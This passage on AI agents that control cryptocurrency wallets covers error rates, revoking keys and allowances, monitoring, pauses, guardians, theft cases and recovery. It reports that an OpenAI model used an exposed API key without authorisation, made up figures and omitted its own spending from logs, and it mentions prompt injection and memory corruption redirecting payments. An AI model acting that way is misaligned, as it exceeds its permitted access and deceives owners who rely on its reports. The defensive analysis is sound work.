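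These restrictions should cover other credentials too. According to The Paypers, OpenAI disclosed in September that a model had used an exposed API key without authorisation and then made up figures it couldn't retrieve. An agent can move money with an API key for an exchange or a signing service, just as it can with a private key.

### Why the error rate remains unknown

OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents of misaligned behaviour by mid-October 2026, according to Grigera Naón. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many runs could have produced such behaviour and how many incidents went undetected. OpenAI cautioned that its September disclosures didn't indicate how often its models misbehave. The Lobstar Wilde transfer is an even poorer guide to frequency, because it became known through the agent's public jokes about it. Less conspicuous errors, such as paying a supplier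 twice the correct amount, probably won't make the news.

Simulations have a known number of attempts, but their results depend heavily on the task. *BazaarBench* (2026) had models buy and sell in a simulated marketplace. Under ordinary instructions, 26.7% of 1,457 agreed transactions went through despite a failure by a tested agent. The rate ranged from 19.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 33.4% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates don't carry over to DeFi, because buying goods from strangers takes different skills than depositing USDC in a known pool.

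*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a very small test that is closer to real wallet use. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted ten wallet tasks, six of which contained an attack. Haiku proposed two swaps without the approvals they needed, one of them in a task with no attack. Either swap would have reverted and cost only gas. The agents also knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful, although the Sepolia case shows that it can have the opposite effect.

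Real trading records show how agents trade with real money, but they usually lack the owner's instructions. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* analysed the trades of 11 agent treasuries on Solana. Such records can show that an agent lost money, but not whether the owner wanted a bad trade or the agent made it by mistake.

Larger tests would help, but even rare errors can add up over months of use. Alqithami proposes a reliability benchmark of 1,000 transactions, including 200 simple transfers, but reports no results from it. If an agent had an independent 1.5% chance of getting each transfer wrong, its chance of completing all 200 correctly would be 0.985^200, or about 5%. A perfect score would be reasonable evidence that the true error rate was below 1.5%, but not that it was far below. At 20 transfers a day, a 1.5% error rate would mean about nine wrong transfers a month.

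## Detecting misuse, revoking authority and recovering funds

An owner who discovers a wrong or stolen payment first has to prevent another. Closing the agent's program isn't enough, because the agent's authority remains valid in the contracts that recorded it. Anyone who copied the session key can still use it from another computer, a lending pool can still use its allowance, and a keeper will still run its job.

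### What the owner has to revoke

| Authority | How the owner withdraws it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | Remove the key from the account's validator module | Allowances and orders that the key created |
| Signed delegation, used or unused | Disable it in the delegation manager contract | Any other delegation the owner signed |
| Token allowance | Set it to zero for each token and spender | Signed permits that could create a new allowance |
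| Installed module | Uninstall it through the account | Allowances granted through the module |
| Account delegation | Submit a new tuple naming the zero address | The account's storage and the original key's authority |
| Open order | Cancel it in the exchange's contract | Copies that traders can still fill, if the owner only asks the website to remove it |
| Keeper registration | Cancel the job and remove the keeper from the contract's permitted callers | Any other keeper with permission to call the contract |
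| Signing service access | Cancel the agent's credential | Transactions the service has already signed |

Unused signatures are easy to miss because they don't appear on the ledger until someone submits them. An owner can cancel an unused permit by submitting another with the same nonce and an amount of zero. An unused authorisation tuple stops working once the account's nonce passes the number in the tuple. MetaMask's framework has a caveat that ties delegations to a shared number, so the owner can cancel all of them at once by raising that number.

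*ERC-7715* defines one request that revokes a permission and another that lists every permission the wallet has granted and not yet revoked. The list doesn't have to include allowances, modules or keeper jobs. The draft also doesn't require the wallet to wait for a block before reporting that a revocation succeeded, so the owner should also check the ledger.

The owner should remove the session key before clearing allowances, because a working key could create them again. A smart account can do both in one batch, but the whole batch usually fails if any call in it reverts. A hostile module whose uninstall function always reverts could therefore keep the session key active if its removal were in the same batch, so the owner should remove that module in a separate request.

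Revocation doesn't help much if a thief has the account's original key, as with many of the hijacked accounts that Li and colleagues studied. The owner then has to move the assets to a new account. After the theft in May, Bankr advised victims to revoke approvals if they couldn't move their assets, according to Bitcoinist.

Forgotten allowances can be expensive. The security firm BlockSec describes an attack on JaredFromSubway, the operator of an automated trading bot. The bot granted allowances for trades but didn't check whether the trades had used them, and an attacker later used the leftover allowances to take the tokens. One wallet lost about 1,475 wrapped ether (a token version of ether), 2.87 million USDC and 2.04 million USDT. JaredFromSubway put the total loss at about $15 million. BlockSec recommends checking allowances after every trade and warns that a simulation can show a profit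 even when the token or pool is hostile.

### An hour from misuse to revocation

Suppose an account holds 60,000 USDC, and an attacker takes over its agent at 23:30. An alert fires 40 minutes later, and the owner signs a revocation 60 minutes after the misuse began. The table compares an agent limited to 500 USDC a day, with none spent yet that day, to an agent that can use an unlimited allowance.

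| Time | Event | Possible loss under the daily cap | Possible loss under the unlimited allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:30 | Misuse begins | 500 USDC | 60,000 USDC |
| 00:00 | The daily window resets | 1,000 USDC | 60,000 USDC |
| 00:10 | The alert fires | 1,000 USDC | 60,000 USDC |
| 00:30 | The owner signs the revocation | 1,000 USDC | 60,000 USDC |
| 00:31 | A block includes it | 1,000 USDC | 60,000 USDC |

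The agent keeps its authority until 00:31, even though the owner signed the revocation earlier. A revocation with too low a fee can wait much longer during congestion, and an attacker who sees it in the mempool can try to make one more withdrawal before it takes effect.

If the misuse had begun at 09:00, no window would have reset and the capped loss would have been 500 USDC. Since it began at 23:30, a revocation that took effect before midnight would have saved the second 500. Under the unlimited allowance, a faster response would have saved none of the 60,000, because a single transaction can take it all. Revoking the allowance would still protect later deposits.

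### Monitoring and automatic pauses

A monitor can check the ledger for new allowances, unfamiliar recipients or an unusual number of trades, but it often detects a transaction only after the transaction is in a block.

An automatic pause takes effect without waiting for the owner. The monitor can have a key that only pauses the agent, while restarting the agent requires the owner's key. Someone who steals the monitor's key can then interrupt the agent's work but can't take any money.

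False alarms are the main drawback of pausing an agent automatically. If an agent sends 100 legitimate transactions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 200, it will pause the agent by mistake about 180 times a year. If real misuse happens only once a year, many owners would begin restarting the agent without investigating.

A false alarm can also cost money directly. In the earlier loan of 20,000 USDC against ten ether, the agent repays part of the loan when ether falls to $2,700, and liquidators can act when it falls below $2,500. Suppose a false alarm pauses the agent at $2,720, and the price drops to $2,480 while the owner is checking the alarm. A liquidator repays 10,000 USDC of the debt and, with a 5% penalty, takes ether worth 10,500 USDC. The owner loses 500 USDC, as much as a thief could take in one day under the cap.

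The pause should still allow loan repayments that the owner authorised in advance. A hijacked agent could repay too early and leave the owner short of cash, but it couldn't send the money to a thief.

### Delays on large transfers

An account can hold transfers above a threshold, such as 1,000 USDC, for 24 hours so that the owner can cancel them. This only works if someone monitors the pending transfers. The delay also holds up legitimate purchases, and an attacker can avoid it by sending smaller amounts unless the account also caps the total.

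The code that runs the delay can also fail. Gnosis Pay, a debit card service whose customers keep their money in Safe accounts, used the Delay and Roles modules from Zodiac. Youngman (2026), in *Post-Mortem*, explains how attackers exploited both on 1 June 2026. The modules could call another contract to check a signature, but they read the result without checking whether the call had succeeded. An attacker could therefore write a contract that failed but returned the code for "valid", and the modules would accept a forged approval. The attackers used this flaw to queue withdrawals from other people's accounts.

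Zodiac's code had contained the flaw since October 2023. The fix was to accept an answer only if the call succeeded. An owner who uses Zodiac Roles to limit an AI agent should check that the installed version includes this fix.

The company that managed Gnosis Pay's treasury detected the first large unauthorised transfer at 06:17 UTC, and the team had found the cause by 08:06, or 109 minutes later. Gnosis Pay took its card services offline, and the operators of a bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, paused it. Youngman gives no time for the shutdown, so the timeline doesn't show how much money a faster pause would have saved.

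The attackers took about $1.5 million, and another $300,000 became inaccessible. The response also interrupted customers' service. The first accounts came back on the evening of 3 June, and 99% of users had full service by 6 June. Gnosis Pay set up an emergency fund for people who urgently needed money in the meantime.

### Guardians and short expiries

A guardian is a person, device or contract with limited emergency powers over an account. For example, any one of three guardians might be able to pause the agent, while replacing a lost owner key might require two guardians and a 48-hour wait. The wait gives the owner time to cancel a fraudulent replacement.

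One careless guardian can stop the agent unnecessarily, and two dishonest ones can take over the account if the owner misses the warning. Requiring more guardians makes a takeover harder but slows a genuine recovery. The agent's session key must not be able to change the guardians. On an upgraded key account, guardians can't block the original key.

Short expiries limit losses even if nobody notices the misuse. A 24-hour session key with the 500 USDC daily cap can lose at most 1,000 USDC, because it can overlap two daily windows. The owner has to renew it every day, though, and may begin approving renewals out of habit. Automatic renewal saves this work, but whoever hijacks the renewal software can keep extending the agent's authority. An expiry during a market fall can also stop the agent from repaying a loan, so a separate repayment permission may need a later expiry.

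### Provider freezes and sole control

In May, Bankr responded to the theft by stopping all swaps, transfers and token launches on its service, according to Bitcoinist. A provider that controls signing can do this within seconds, even while a wallet's owner is asleep, without paying gas or waiting for a block. But Bankr's freeze interrupted service for every customer to contain a breach of 14 wallets, and this kind of freeze doesn't stop a thief who has the keys.

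An owner with sole control of the account doesn't depend on a provider's judgement and can't be locked out by its mistake. But nobody else can respond if the owner is ill or asleep, or has lost the key. A guardian who can pause the account but not spend from it gives the owner much of the benefit of a provider's freeze.

Stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens after a theft. On 29 October 2026, attackers moved about $6.36 billion out of the exchange Binance, most of it within about 20 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. Reports don't attribute the theft to an AI agent, but the theft provides some of the best public measurements of how fast issuers can freeze tokens.

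Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing the analytics firm TRM Labs, says that Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main withdrawals and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Tether claims that it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the incident, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). Tether may have included later freezes or started counting when someone reported the theft. TRM's time is more useful because it starts from an event on the ledger.

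Freezes eventually covered about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the total. The attackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. An owner whose agent loses 1,000 USDC probably won't get a 40-minute response, because issuers had an unusually strong reason to act quickly for Binance.

Some networks have an emergency group with wider powers. In April 2026, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, moved 30,766 ether out of a thief's wallet without the thief's signature, according to the newsletter Cryptopolitan. The ether was worth $71 million, about a quarter of the amount stolen. Ethereum's main network has no such council.

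| Case | What the interval measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | Main withdrawals to Tether's first freeze | 37 minutes |
| Gnosis Pay, June 2026 | First alert to finding the cause | 109 minutes |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Theft to the council's transfer | Two days |
| OpenAI's model and the test wallet, June 2026 | Spending to discovery | 91 days |

These intervals measure different things, and three of the cases involved large thefts with professional investigators, so they don't show how quickly one person with one agent would typically respond. The OpenAI case shows how long misuse can go unnoticed when nobody is losing much money.

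### Agents that nobody can stop

A developer can deliberately build an agent that nobody can stop. The account might have no owner key, no guardian and no way to change its rules, while the agent's signing key stays inside a trusted execution environment that never releases it. Depositors then know that the developer can't take their money or change the strategy later. The same design prevents anyone from correcting a bug or responding to a hijacked agent.

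A daily spending cap protects much less in this design, because its main benefit is to give someone time to revoke the permission. At 500 USDC a day, an attacker can empty an account of 60,000 USDC in 120 days, even if the theft is detected. An expiry date or a lifetime cap would limit the total loss.

Switching off the server isn't a reliable substitute for revoking the agent's authority. If the agent runs on several machines, another copy can continue. If only one enclave has the key, switching it off may make the money inaccessible. A safer design lets each depositor withdraw their own share at any time, under rules that neither the agent nor the developer can change. It could also allow a pause that ends automatically after a day and never blocks withdrawals, which would keep most of the protection against a dishonest developer.

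### Which key acted, and why

The ledger gives strong evidence of which key signed a transaction, what the transaction contained, which block included it and what it changed. Investigators can use it to tell agents' transactions apart only if each agent has its own session key.

The onchain record can't show who controlled the key. According to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, a transaction at 20:20 UTC carried 50 signed authorisation tuples and attached the attackers' code to one of Binance's main wallets. Four minutes later, a single call took about 167,464 ether and 1.6 billion USDT. Attaching the code required a valid signature from the wallet's key, but it remains unclear who could obtain one.

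Binance said it had found no evidence of a leaked private key. Its early findings suggested that the attacker had compromised an engineer's laptop and may have used it to submit unauthorised withdrawals, and it later found further points of entry. This is consistent with the valid signature, because an intruder can make a signing system sign without copying its key, as an attacker who hijacks an agent does.

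To find out why an agent made a payment, an investigator needs records from outside the blockchain:

- the owner's request and the limits in force at the time
- every web page, message and memory entry the model read, with its source
- the model's version, its exact output and the tool call that the agent's software received
- the signing service's decision, including the rules it applied and any approval from the owner
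- the signed bytes and the transaction's hash

Comparing these records can distinguish causes that look identical on the ledger. If the thief's address first appears in a web page, prompt injection is the likely cause. If it first appears in a stored memory, someone may have corrupted the memory. If the model provider's log has the correct address but the agent's software received a different one, something between them changed it. An address that appears in none of the inputs suggests a model error. Algithami's proposed Policy Decision Record would put the signing service's part of these records in a standard form.

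The agent must not be able to edit these logs or be their only author, because it may leave out its own spending, as OpenAI's model did. The owner can also publish a hash of each day's log on a blockchain, which would expose later changes but wouldn't prove the original entries were true. The owner should also be cautious about a model's recorded reasoning, because it may not accurately describe what caused the decision.

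Detailed logs can reveal the owner's finances and private messages. Software should remove keys and passwords before it stores the logs, and the owner should limit who can read them.

### Reimbursement and recovery

Victims have often got their money back from a company rather than from the thief. Gnosis absorbed the Gnosis Pay losses and restored its customers' balances. Binance promised to cover its losses from its emergency fund and other resources, and Bankr promised to repay its 14 victims. Repayment depends on the company having enough money and accepting responsibility. An owner with sole control of an account usually has no company to ask, and a valid signature can make it harder to show that a payment was unauthorised.

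Tether returns frozen tokens by reissuing them, so a freeze alone doesn't recover funds. The Paypers reports that Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and returned about 1.2 billion from fraud and theft to owners and law enforcement. The returned amount is about 17% of the total, but this isn't a recovery rate for theft victims, because the total also includes the recent Binance freeze and funds frozen under sanctions.

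Several people may claim the same frozen money. Financial Express' *Binance hack* reports that legal experts have questioned who has the right to Binance's frozen funds, especially when claims cross borders. Freezes can also affect people who had nothing to do with a theft. Daodu (2026) reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the wallets the issuers targeted didn't belong to hackers.

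Thieves can make recovery harder by passing the money through many accounts. Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* (2026) found that launderers in the second half of 2025 moved smaller amounts through more intermediaries over longer periods. The slower pace gives investigators more time to request a freeze, but they have to trace the money through more accounts first. For a loss of a few hundred dollars, that work could easily cost more than the amount stolen.
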